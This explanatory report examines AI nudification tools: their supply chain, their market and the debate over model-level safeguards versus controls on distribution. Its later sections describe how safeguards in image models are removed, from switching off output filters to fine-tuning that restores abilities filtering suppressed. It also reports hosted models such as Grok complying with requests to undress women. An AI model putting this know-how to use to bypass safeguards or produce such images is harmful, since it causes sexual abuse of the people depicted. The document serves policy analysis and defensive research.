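# Stopping AI Nudification Tools: Safeguards in the Model or Controls on Distribution

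## How a nudification tool is built, sold and found

A nudification tool is an app, website or chat bot that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image or video. If the person has not consented, the output is called synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (synthetic NCII), to distinguish it from real intimate pictures shared without permission. Women and girls are the main targets.

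AI nudification drew wide notice in December 2017, when users of the forum Reddit made fake nudes of famous women with a face-swapping model. In 2019 an app named DeepNude automated the process. It worked only on women because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. In late December 2025 users of the social network X sent large numbers of requests to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and thousands of sexualised images appeared in public replies. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, compare the 2017 and 2025 episodes and find the same gendered pattern of abuse despite very different technology.

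Governments, companies and campaigners have tried to stop nudification tools both upstream, in the AI model, and downstream, in the services that a finished tool needs to reach people and that its images need to spread. Whoever trains or runs a model can add model-level safeguards by filtering its training data, removing abilities from it, or checking users' requests and the model's outputs. The downstream services include app stores, search engines, advertising, payment, hosting and social networks. A service that many tools depend on and few companies provide is a choke point, because one refusal there affects many tools at once. People disagree about which approach suppresses the abuse better, and the answer depends on the details of how a fake image comes to be made.

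### From training data to a finished tool

Suppose a man copies a photograph of a colleague from her public profile and wants a nude version of it. The software he will use began with a training set, which is a collection of images that a developer gathered, often by copying billions of captioned pictures from the web. Researchers have found pornography, non-consensual images and known child sexual abuse material in general-purpose training sets. The developer uses the training set to train a base model, a general image generator that learns what bodies look like, among many other things.

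A nudification model replaces the clothed part of a picture with an invented body and leaves the face and background unchanged. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, distinguish this "undress" image from two other products: a fully generated sexual scene that includes the person, and a short video that animates the photograph. All three can now be made from a single picture.

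The options for controlling the base model depend on how its developer releases it. A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set by training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion, Flux or the video generator Wan, then run them on their own machine and change them. Some people publish changed copies, called forks, which the original developer doesn't control. The developer doesn't see what users ask for, so it can only act before release. A hosted model, such as Grok or Google's Gemini, stays on its operator's servers, so the operator sees each request and can refuse it.

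A base model may draw nudes badly or fail to draw a particular person. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on new examples to add or strengthen the ability. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with little computing power. It leaves the base model unchanged and stores the new learning in a small file that users load alongside the model, like a plug-in. A LoRA may teach a sexual pose or style, or one person's likeness, for which about twenty photographs are enough.

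These files circulate through model-sharing sites, the best known of which are Hugging Face and Civitai. In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable tools for making deepfakes of identifiable people. A sharing site can also run models for its visitors, which gives it the same power to refuse requests as any other host. In June 2026 the nonprofit AI Forensics tested the most popular image editors running on Hugging Face with an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to make her topless. Seven of nine complied, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

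The last step in building a nudification tool is to put a website, app or bot around the model. The operator of a nudification site hosts the model, so it receives every photograph and could refuse any of them, but it makes its money by accepting them. Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that many tools ask only for a photograph, so a safeguard that looks for forbidden words in a prompt has no text to check. One operator can also supply others. Of the 20 websites that Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, five sold their best-paying customers access through an API, which lets another program send in photographs and collect the results.

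Nobody has established which models the commercial tools run on. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and online abuse, names Stable Diffusion and Flux as typical foundations in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). But Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the tools to particular models, since operators advertise "AI" without naming the model. The best direct evidence comes from 4chan, an anonymous forum, rather than the commercial sites. Cui and colleagues ran detection software over sexual images from one 4chan board and attributed 42.4% of the wholly generated pictures to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan. They left out undressed photographs, the core product of the commercial sites, because the software cannot attribute them reliably. This uncertainty matters because a safeguard inside a large company's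 chatbot would not affect the sites if they run on open-weight models.

### From the first search to the last copy

A man with a photograph of a woman may find a tool through an app store, a search result, an advertisement or a link on a forum. Most sites give away a few images and then charge by credit or subscription, payable by card, cryptocurrency or an in-app currency. The picture arrives within minutes. He may keep it, send it to a group chat, post it on a forum or use it to threaten her. If it appears on a public platform and she learns of it, she can ask for its removal. Platforms can then block further copies through hash-sharing, in which they exchange digital fingerprints of known abusive images instead of the images themselves. Ding and Suresh object that removal leaves the work to the person depicted, while the tools go on producing new pictures for her to report.

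| Step | Who could refuse | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer that collects the images | Upstream |
| Base model | The developer that trains and releases it | Upstream |
| Fine-tune or LoRA | The person who makes it; the base model's developer only in advance | Upstream |
| Model-sharing site | The site, by rejecting or deleting the file | Downstream, unless the site runs the model |
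| App or website | The operator; hosting and domain companies | Upstream for whoever runs the model, downstream for its suppliers |
| Discovery | App stores, search engines, advertising platforms, social networks | Downstream |
| Payment | Card networks, payment processors, sellers of in-app currency | Downstream |
| Generation | Whoever runs the model; on a home computer, only the user | Upstream |
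| Sharing | Social networks, forums, messaging services, file hosts | Downstream |
| Removal | The same platforms, and search engines | Downstream |

Model-sharing sites are hard to classify because they distribute the model itself. This report counts them as downstream because a site that only stores a model file neither trains nor runs it. Ding and colleagues draw a similar line in their map of the supply chain, which draws on more than a hundred sources and sorts eleven categories of technology into five roles. They place models under creation, with training datasets and user interfaces, and model-sharing sites under infrastructure, with cloud and domain companies. The other three roles are distribution (platforms that carry the images), discovery (deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores) and monetisation (payment processors).

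The map also explains a common failure. One model can be available through several interfaces, so closing one may not cut off access to it. When X restricted Grok's image replies to paying subscribers in January 2026, journalists found that free users could still use the same capability through Grok's own website and app. The map does not show how much a refusal at one point reduces activity at the next, and Ding and colleagues call for research on this.

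### The paying user and the home user

Two kinds of people make these images, and they depend on different things. One is the paying user, who needs a photograph, a few clicks and some money. In July 2024, Gibson and colleagues went through their 20 sites, without uploading any pictures, to record what this customer sees. Nineteen of the sites were marketed as tools for undressing women. Half offered to place the person in a sexual act, and only half mentioned that the user should have her consent. This customer cannot repair the service if it breaks, and he relies on others to list it, host it and process his payment.

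Home users download an open-weight model, add fine-tunes or LoRAs, and generate images on their own computers. A consumer graphics card is enough for still images, but video needs a more expensive one. With step-by-step guides, users no longer need a background in machine learning, though the work still takes patience. Once they have the files, no app store, card network or hosting company can stop them from generating images, and deleting the original file from a sharing site does not delete their copies. Downstream controls apply again only if they share the results.

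Newcomers and experienced users gather in different places. In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied about 282,000 comments on 4chan and 78,000 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On Reddit, promoters earned credits by steering curious newcomers to paid tools through referral links. On 4chan, experienced users looked down on paid tools and taught others to build their own set-ups.

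A third group, the requesters, post photographs and hope that a skilled stranger will do the work. It is unclear how often this succeeds. Cui and colleagues found that 22.6% of 16,876 requests on their board drew a response in early 2026, while Medeiros and colleagues put the figure at 0.4% in the thread they followed. The studies covered different boards and dates, and they also defined success differently. Cui and colleagues counted a request as met if the same face appeared in any sexual image in the same thread, whereas Medeiros and colleagues looked for a direct reply that their software had labelled as shared material. Even at the higher rate, most requests go unmet. Requesters can then give up, pay for a tool or learn to make the images themselves. Some do learn. Of 172 named 4chan users who posted generated images, 71 had started in another role, and 40 of those had first exchanged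 posts with someone who taught. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so these named users may not be typical.

A small number of home users can supply a much larger public. In Cui and colleagues' data, 61 named accounts posted a fifth of the 24,105 sexual images and videos, and some of these accounts advertised private commissions for a fee. Measures that deter only unskilled users would not stop these suppliers.

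### How large the market is

In July 2026, ISD published the broadest recent count, identifying 181 websites that let users upload pictures of real people and make sexual images or videos from them. Together the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest drew more than 9 million. ISD's summary lists starting prices of about one dollar an image, but its breakdown of charges lists credits at 10 to 50 cents per generation.

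ISD found the sites by searching Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms such as "nudify", "undress" and "deepfake" and following links from the results. It also collected links from social media posts that contained similar words. A reviewer checked that each site offered nudification, but nobody generated an image to confirm that it worked. The method misses tools advertised in other words, as well as private groups and anything outside the openly searchable web. It also includes some face-swap, clothes-changing and general editing sites whose makers may not have intended this use. The 181 sites do not include apps or Telegram bots.

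The visitor figures come from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic by modelling and had no data for 21 of the sites. If the total adds up each site's audience separately, a person who tries three sites in a month is counted three times. Some visitors may also leave without making anything. The figures exclude people who run the software on their own computers. The 40 million figure is therefore a fair indication of interest in ready-made tools but a poor guide to the number of abusers or images.

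### Four measures of success

Claims that an intervention "worked" rest on at least four different quantities.

**Tools available** means the sites, apps, bots and downloadable models that function at a given time. They are hard to count. ISD found at least a dozen groups of domains that appeared to share an operator, so a business may lose one address without being harmed. It is also unclear which apps to include. ISD's *Popular image generation models are creating deepfake nudes* (2026) quotes its analyst Leonie Oehmig on apps that "look more innocent" but still undress people.

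**Tools easy to find** are those an ordinary user can come across without special knowledge. In March 2026, ISD's searches of the Apple and Google app stores returned numerous nudification apps, but in June the same search terms returned none. The apps had become less visible, though the searches don't show how many photo editors and face-swap apps could still create nude images under a blander description.

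**Images made** is the measure most people have in mind, but almost no one can observe it. Operators do not publish their output, and nobody tracks what people make on home computers. Researchers instead count visits or requests, which can rise or fall without a matching change in the number of images. ISD counted more than 33,000 posts in February 2026 and 15,000 in March asking Grok to alter women's appearance, although by then Grok seemed to have stopped complying. Fewer visible tools may not mean fewer images either, since over half the visits to the ten busiest sites come from people who go straight to the address. Some people who lose a tool move to another, which is called displacement. Others give up because of the added cost or effort, known as friction, and only they reduce the number of images made.

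The number of people harmed can differ widely from the number of images. In Cui and colleagues' data, the fifty most targeted celebrities account for about a sixth of all the material. Deleting all of it would sharply reduce the number of images but reduce the number of people harmed by only fifty. Private individuals appear in more than half of the material, but each features in only a few items. Those items rarely leave the thread where they first appear, so removing a platform's most widely copied fakes would help few of these people.

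The severity of harm also varies, and a count of images doesn't capture this because a picture that stays on one phone counts the same as one sent to the victim's employer. ISD did not try to count victims or measure what they suffered. Official reports would undercount victims, because many are unwilling to come forward and others never learn that the picture exists.

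## Three views on where to act

Almost nobody who writes about nudification tools defends them, but writers disagree about who should act against them and who should bear the burden. AI-safety researchers and child-protection groups want the companies that train models to build safeguards into them. A coalition of US state attorneys general and several campaign groups put more emphasis on controlling distribution through services such as search engines, app stores and payment companies. Civil-liberties groups, the adult industry and advocates of open models urge restraint, because they expect both kinds of control to restrict lawful speech and research as well as abuse.

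The camps overlap. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI co-wrote both the fullest paper in favour of model-level safeguards and a paper that supports the case for choke points. Hugging Face helped write child-safety principles for AI developers and also campaigns against some legal duties on open models. Few of these people want only one kind of control, but they differ over which kind to rely on most.

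### Safeguards in the model

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the small number of companies that can train a good video generator. The researchers searched three Reddit forums devoted to sexual AI content for the names of ten popular families of open-weight video models. Two families, Wan and Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for about 86% of the hits. The count covers all kinds of sexual content, so it only indirectly measures the abuse of real people.

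Their next premise is that developers could foresee the misuse, because the same thing had happened with still images in 2022. In April, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 as a hosted model. It had filtered sexual pictures out of the training data, and it blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. The model's training data included pornography, and users could switch off its filter for sexual images. DreamBooth, a method for teaching such a model one person's face from three to five photographs, followed a month later. Communities devoted to non-consensual images formed within months. The comparison supports the claim that a company releasing an open video model in 2025 could have foreseen the misuse.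 It doesn't show how much DALL-E 2's safeguards achieved, because outsiders also couldn't modify the model.

Kamachee and colleagues' third premise is that requiring extra effort prevents a good deal of abuse, because many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. They accept that no safeguard will stop a skilled and determined person.

They conclude that a developer contributes to avoidable harm if it trains a realistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual material, adds no adequate safeguards after training, and then publishes the weights. They do not want to prohibit open-weight models, which they value for safety research and for spreading power over AI more widely. They want developers to filter the training data, suppress any remaining ability to generate sexual material, test whether fine-tuning restores it, and widen access in stages. They found no mention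 of suppression after training or of staged release in the technical reports for the ten model families. They wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

The friction premise is the weakest of the three. Kamachee and colleagues cite one article about deepfake bullying in schools as evidence of perpetrators' age and skill. The reasoning also has a gap, because a teenager who uses a nudification site never handles the model. The site's operator does, and can serve every customer after overcoming a safeguard once. Safeguards in an open-weight model would therefore deter unskilled users only if they made ready-made tools scarcer, more expensive or worse. The premise is much stronger for hosted chatbots, because unskilled users prompt the model directly, as X's users did with Grok.

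Child-protection groups take a similar position. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written by the US nonprofit Thorn with All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, sets out principles under the headings Develop, Deploy and Maintain. Under these principles, developers should remove child sexual abuse material from training data. They should also keep pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content, since a model can combine the two to produce abuse images that were not in its training data. Before release, they should test whether the model will make such images, and companies that host other people's models should assess those too. Thorn lists eleven companies that have committed to the principles, including Google, OpenAI, Stability AI and Civitai. Alibaba, which makes Wan, is not on the list.

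Thorn left app stores and domain registrars out of its guidance to concentrate on the organisations with the most opportunity for "upstream, scaled impact". It still calls for some downstream action under Maintain, where it asks platforms and search engines to remove nudification services that people use on pictures of children.

Thorn invites readers to apply its principles to intimate images of adults. A developer can try to block every sexual image of a child because all such images are abusive, whoever asks for them, but that reasoning does not extend to sexual images of adults, which may be lawful and wanted.

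### Is the cat already out of the bag?

An open release cannot be undone, which leads to the most common objection to model-level safeguards. Suppose nine developers filter their training data carefully and a tenth does not. Anyone who wants to make fake nudes can download the tenth model, so the other nine have spent money and limited their products for nothing. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion are already public, so on this view the tenth model is already available. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

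Kamachee and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to digital piracy. Free copies of films and music have been available online for decades, and nobody has managed to eliminate them. But they cite Smith (2023), who found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, and Danaher (2017), who concluded that people turned towards legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. Determined users could still find pirated copies, but many casual users did not bother.

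These findings are good evidence that friction can reduce the use of something that remains available. But both concern search engines, which are a downstream control, so they are weak evidence for model-level safeguards. They do not show that a safeguard in one model helps when a model without safeguards is just as easy to download. The comparison with piracy is also limited because someone who cannot find a free film can rent it, while a man who wants a fake nude of his colleague has no legitimate version to buy. He may give up or search harder, and film sales figures offer little guidance on which is more likely.

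Kamachee and colleagues' second reply is that early choices by large developers shape what everyone else builds. Their example is LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned web images released in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its makers issued a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had used the original to train many models, including versions of Stable Diffusion that people still use. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers should take care early because the effects of careless choices last this long. They add that companies can use the argument that it is already too late for safeguards as an excuse for a race to the bottom.

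The LAION example also supports the other side, because it shows how long an unsafe model stays in use. The objection is strongest where models already in circulation are good enough for abusers' purposes, as they are for still images of naked bodies. It is weaker where a new model would add something abusers want and cannot yet get, such as longer or more convincing video, because they would then have a reason to prefer the new model, and its safeguards would affect what they can do.

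### Marginal risk

This difference between old and new abilities is an example of marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already cause without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk and used digitally altered intimate images as one of two worked examples. Its 25 authors came from universities, companies and open-source organisations.

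| Step | What Kapoor and colleagues concluded about altered intimate images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping already made this possible; people had used one Telegram bot to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | Social networks can limit the spread, and a nonprofit coordinates the removal of known images |
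| Evidence of added risk | Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a chosen person, non-experts can then use the result, and guardrails are easy to remove |
| Ease of new defences | Stopping the spread of the base models is "generally not feasible"; action against specially tailored models and against the images is |
| Uncertainty | People will go on misusing older models even if later ones are safer, and may move to anonymous or encrypted platforms |

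They concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of this abuse. They judged the marginal risk low in early 2024 for their other example, the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because attackers already had capable tools and defenders could use the same ones. The contrast is important because this paper is often cited in defence of open models. They agreed with the critics about the harm from intimate images, though not always about the remedy.

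The result depends on the baseline. Open image generators added a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop, but another one of similar quality adds little compared with those people have already downloaded, which is the cat-out-of-the-bag argument. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines and also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. They note that their method is an incomplete guide to release because it does not weigh a model's benefits against the risk it adds.

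### Choke points

Two of these authors, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had a more general reason to look beyond the model. In their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on facts the model does not have. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a fraudulent web page. The email may look like any other message with an urgent deadline and a link. The fraud is on the page, which the model never receives. To be sure of preventing phishing emails, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses are a better defence because they can check the link itself.

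A nudification request doesn't show whether the person pictured has consented. If an adult performer uploads her own photograph and asks for a nude version, and a stranger then uploads the same photograph with the same request, the two inputs are identical, so a model-level safeguard has to block both or allow both.

Joined to what Kapoor and colleagues found about open models, this gives the case for choke points in four steps:

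1. Nothing in a photograph or a prompt reliably shows whether the person depicted has consented.
2. A safeguard in the model must therefore block lawful images along with abusive ones, or let some abuse through.
3. Nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.
4. Commercial tools still need other companies to list them, advertise them and process their payments. These companies are few, they can act after a tool appears, and they can see what the tool's operator claims it is for.

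The main effort should therefore go into the services around the model. The fourth step comes more from law enforcement and campaigners than from Narayanan and Kapoor, who mainly had in mind the places where people use harmful outputs, such as inboxes and social networks. In August 2025 the coalition of attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment platforms. According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Tech Companies*, they noted that search engines already restrict results for queries such as how to build a bomb, and asked for similar limits on searches for "undress apps" and "nudify apps". They asked payment platforms to refuse sellers of such material. In *Attorney General Bonta to Companies*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the recipients as "indirectly part of the ecosystem".

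Other campaigners go further and blame the intermediaries. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a coalition of 55 US civil-society groups asked state attorneys general in May 2026 to take legal action against Apple and Google over the apps in their stores. In its letter, the coalition accuses the two companies of "driving and profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic". EPIC's support shows that some groups concerned with digital rights favour legal action against intermediaries.

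The consent argument is sound, but it is weaker for nudification than for phishing, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception to their rule. After a reader objected, they reclassified it as a clear example of the rule, because the only way to refuse the abusive images is to refuse all intimate images. They added that refusing all nudes is a "worthwhile tradeoff" that many developers make, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd. So a developer doesn't need to know who has consented if it is willing to refuse consensual nudes too. For hosted models, then, Narayanan and Kapoor differ little from the supporters of model-level safeguards.

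They add that a company hosting a model can review hundreds of requests from one account and judge the pattern afterwards, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. They want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right for nudification, and the useful question is how much each measure achieves.

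#### The argument since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor later restated their position more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They write that the primary defences against misuse must lie downstream of the model. They grant that training a model to refuse can make misuse harder for casual wrongdoers, but they oppose "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit how many people can obtain a powerful ability. Their examples include making models "forget" abilities that have both good and bad uses, and restricting other developers' freedom to fine-tune. Both resemble measures that Kamachee and colleagues recommend, so the two sides do conflict on open-weight models.

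Kapoor and Narayanan object that nonproliferation is hard to enforce, concentrates the market in a few companies, and leaves society exposed when the one barrier fails. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". They use "chokepoint" to mean control of the model, while in debates about app stores and payments it means control of distribution. The same logic would count against relying on the card networks alone.

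Both essays draw their main examples from cyberattacks and biological weapons. Resilience is harder to imagine for nudification, because a woman cannot protect her photographs from misuse the way a software company can use AI to find and repair its own flaws before an attacker does. Once someone has made a fake, downstream defences can at best limit who sees it. Choke points that shut down the tool avoid this problem, but those that act on the finished image do not.

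### Restraint

Advocates of restraint point out that much sexual expression is lawful. They argue that a company that can be punished for leaving abuse online, but not for removing lawful material, will remove too much. If the company is a card network or a dominant platform, the people it excludes may have no alternative service and no court to appeal to. These advocates conclude that the law should target the people who make and spread abusive images, and that any duty on intermediaries should be narrow and open to challenge.

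In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, applied this reasoning to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law that requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. EFF objects that the removal rule covers a wider range of material than the law's own definition of abusive imagery. It says the law has no safeguard against false reports and doesn't protect platforms that reject them, and it expects small sites to delete reported material without investigating because they lack the time. It also fears that messaging services will abandon encryption to inspect what users send. Eleven other organisations joined its letter to the Senate. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, similarly worries that subjective legal terms such as "humiliating" and "degrading" could lead platforms to remove a family beach photograph.

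EFF proposes enforcing and improving existing laws instead. It says 48 US states have laws against distributing non-consensual intimate images, in addition to older laws on harassment, defamation and extortion. In a separate statement on generative models, EFF warns against creating a property right in people's digital "replicas", which it says would stifle satire. The laws it prefers generally apply after the harm is done, and they require someone to identify the culprit, which is difficult on forums where most people post anonymously.

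#### Payment companies as censors

The objection to private power is strongest for payments. EFF argues that a handful of banks, processors and card companies can decide what speech exists online, and cites the financial blockade of WikiLeaks in 2010, when the site faced no criminal charges in the United States. In an older post, EFF complained that censorship by such companies "isn't subject to judicial appeal".

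A dispute over video games in July 2025 illustrates how overblocking happens. According to the news site 404 Media, the campaign group Collective Shout wrote to payment companies on 11 July asking them to stop serving gaming platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. On 15 July the game store Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content", citing its payment processors. On 23 July another store, Itch.io, delisted every game marked as not safe for work. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that the affected works included a teen-rated romantic comedy and an alternate-history art book with no sexual content. *Don't Let MasterCard and Visa Censor Games*, a petition by the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, says that such censorship always harms vulnerable groups and that LGBTQ+ work suffered here.

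Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), saying that it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allows all lawful purchases. But PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games* reports that the processors between Mastercard and Steam had cited Mastercard's rule against "illegal or brand-damaging transactions". Each company could say another was responsible, and a game's author had no obvious person to appeal to.

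The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade body, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in its *Statement for the Record* (2025) that 63% of the people in its 2023 survey had lost an account with a bank or payment service. One performer told the coalition that her bank closed her account without explanation and said she could not appeal. The survey figure comes from an interested party and doesn't show how many closures were mistakes. The coalition blames official guidance on human trafficking, which it says led banks to treat routine payments to adult performers as signs of crime and to close accounts instead of assessing each one. This explanation is more relevant to nudification than the percentage, because a rule against nudification tools could affect lawful adult businesses in the same way.

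The American Civil Liberties Union had made a similar complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2023. *Sex Workers and Legal Advocates File Federal Trade Commission Complaint Against Mastercard* attributes the removal of lawful material to Mastercard's vague rules, platforms' excessive caution and poor automated tools. PC Gamer reports that the FTC has since told Mastercard not to tolerate "unlawful debanking" by companies on its network. Payment companies therefore face opposing pressures, because the state attorneys general want them to refuse more customers.

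None of these examples involves a nudification tool, and the games campaign concerned a far broader category. A site that advertises that it can undress women is easier to identify than an "inappropriate" game, but other products are less obvious. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) describes a spectrum from apps openly sold for sexualising real people to general face-swapping software that some people misuse. The risk of overblocking is small for the openly sold apps and grows as a company tries to cover more general software.

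#### Limits on open models

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the effects of automated systems, commented on the European Union's ban on nudifier apps, which Euronews (2026) reported would apply from 2 December 2026. The group objects to holding a provider liable for every conceivable use, because no provider can guarantee that users will never get round its protections. It does not oppose safeguards, and says most large general-purpose systems already have them.

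Open-model advocates have pressed the same objection in other disputes. In 2024 Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face told California legislators that the makers of general-purpose open models could not control what users did without seriously harming privacy. In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux, to oppose part of a California bill on AI transparency. The bill provides for revoking licences, while open-source licences are meant to be permanent. Neither bill was about nudification, and some of these organisations make or distribute the models in question. But both disputes concern the same practical problem, that a developer has little control over a model after releasing it.

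The case from research rests on the benefits of open models that Kapoor and colleagues describe. Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works and to repeat experiments after a company has withdrawn a product. Built-in safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work. For example, researchers who simulated online behaviour needed a model that would produce toxic comments. Kapoor and colleagues add that with closed models, a few companies decide for everyone what is acceptable.

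These are strong reasons to keep open-weight models legal, but weaker reasons to leave pornography in the training data. The example of toxic comments concerns language models, and few research projects need an image generator that can undress a stranger in a photo. Adults who want to make consensual sexual images would lose the most from filtering. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which arises because a model uses the same or very similar abilities to make consensual and abusive images.

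Open-source advocates disagree about the remedy. The Next Web reported in 2026 that some say a site like Hugging Face is no more a nudification service than any cloud provider is, and that the safeguard belongs in the model and in the law. This position relieves the model-sharing site of responsibility but returns it to the developers whom other advocates want to protect.

### Questions of fact

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much lawful expression is worth losing to prevent one fake image. Others depend on facts that people can measure:

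- Once a model's weights are public, how much work does it take to restore an ability that the developer removed? Kamachee and colleagues expect the work to deter many people. Their critics expect abusers to use an older model or wait for someone else to do it.
- When a company runs the model itself, can it refuse abusive requests reliably, and how many harmless ones does it refuse as well?
- If a model-sharing site deletes abusive fine-tunes and LoRAs, do they become scarce or reappear elsewhere?
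- Do people give up when app stores, search engines and advertisers stop leading them to a tool? The piracy studies suggest that some would, but those people had a lawful alternative.
- When payment and hosting companies withdraw, do operators close or find replacements, and how many lawful businesses lose their accounts too?
- Does removing images and closing the sites that share them reduce the abuse, and how much legitimate material disappears with them?
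- Can lawsuits and bans reach the people who run the tools, or do they mainly affect companies that already obey the law?
- How far do the answers hold for other misuse of AI, where the harmful output may be harder to recognise and the attacker may not need a shop, a search engine or a card payment?

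## Whether safeguards survive once a model's weights are public

A developer cannot protect an open-weight model after releasing it, so a built-in safeguard is useful only if removing it takes more work than abusers, or the people who supply them, are willing to do.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, measure a safeguard by how long an abuser would need to get the image he wants. He may first spend time t₁ altering the model, and he then makes Q attempts, each taking time t₂. The safeguard is strong enough if the total, t₁ + t₂ × Q, exceeds a limit that the developer chooses, such as 20 years. Users usually can't change the weights of a hosted model, so its developer has to make Q very large. For an open-weight model, Creţu and colleagues say the developer should aim for a t₁ close to the effort of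 training a new model from scratch.

Nobody has shown that a safeguard in an image model meets that standard. But the work of removing one varies a great deal.

| Safeguard | Where the protection lies | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | In a separate program that checks finished pictures | A changed setting |
| Filtered training data | In what the model never learned | New pictures, some skill and computing time |
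| Unlearning | In later training that suppresses an ability the model had | The same, though often fewer pictures and less time |
| Resistant unlearning | In weights that a developer has adjusted to make retraining fail | More retraining or a different method; how much more is unclear |

Only one person has to do this work, because others can download the result as a fork or a LoRA.

### A filter beside the model

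The filter that came with Stable Diffusion 1.0 was a classifier, a separate program that inspected each finished picture. The model could still generate nudes, and users could switch the classifier off without training images, retraining or special equipment. Someone can also publish a fork without the classifier.

Such a filter keeps users from seeing nudity they didn't ask for, but does little to stop anyone who wants it. Kamachee and colleagues think such filters are worth adding, but focus on measures that are harder for users to remove. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes the same weakness in programs that check prompts, and reports that unlearning has become the main technique for making open-weight image models safer.

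### Leaving sexual pictures out of the training data

To filter training data, a developer runs a classifier that scores each picture for how likely it is to be sexual, then drops those above a cut-off. In *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), researchers training a faster version of Flux kept only pictures that scored below 0.2, which left over 90% of a LAION collection. Lowering the cut-off removes more sexual pictures but also more harmless ones. Outsiders can seldom judge the choice of cut-off, because developers rarely describe their training data in detail.

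If a model was trained without nude images, a user has to teach it to produce them rather than restore a hidden ability, so the protection depends on how hard that is. Creţu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this, though they filtered out images of children rather than nudity, in line with the child-safety principles that Thorn helped write. For legal and ethical reasons, they measured how easily a model could produce a harmless stand-in for abuse images, a child wearing glasses.

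The researchers trained models from scratch on collections of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures, with and without filtering out pictures of children. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 93.9% of the pictures of children in a test sample, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. The researchers estimate that over 500,000 pictures of children remained in the larger collection after filtering. Human raters then judged what each model produced.

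Filtering made the task only slightly harder. With the filtered models, no more than 12 attempts were needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, which means that more than a fifth of attempts worked. The children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models, so filtering had weakened the models' ability to depict children without removing it.

Fine-tuning then undid most of the effect. The researchers trained the filtered models on 1,000 pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. Afterwards, the filtered model originally trained on the smaller collection needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other filtered model needed no more than its own. The age gap shrank to about three years.

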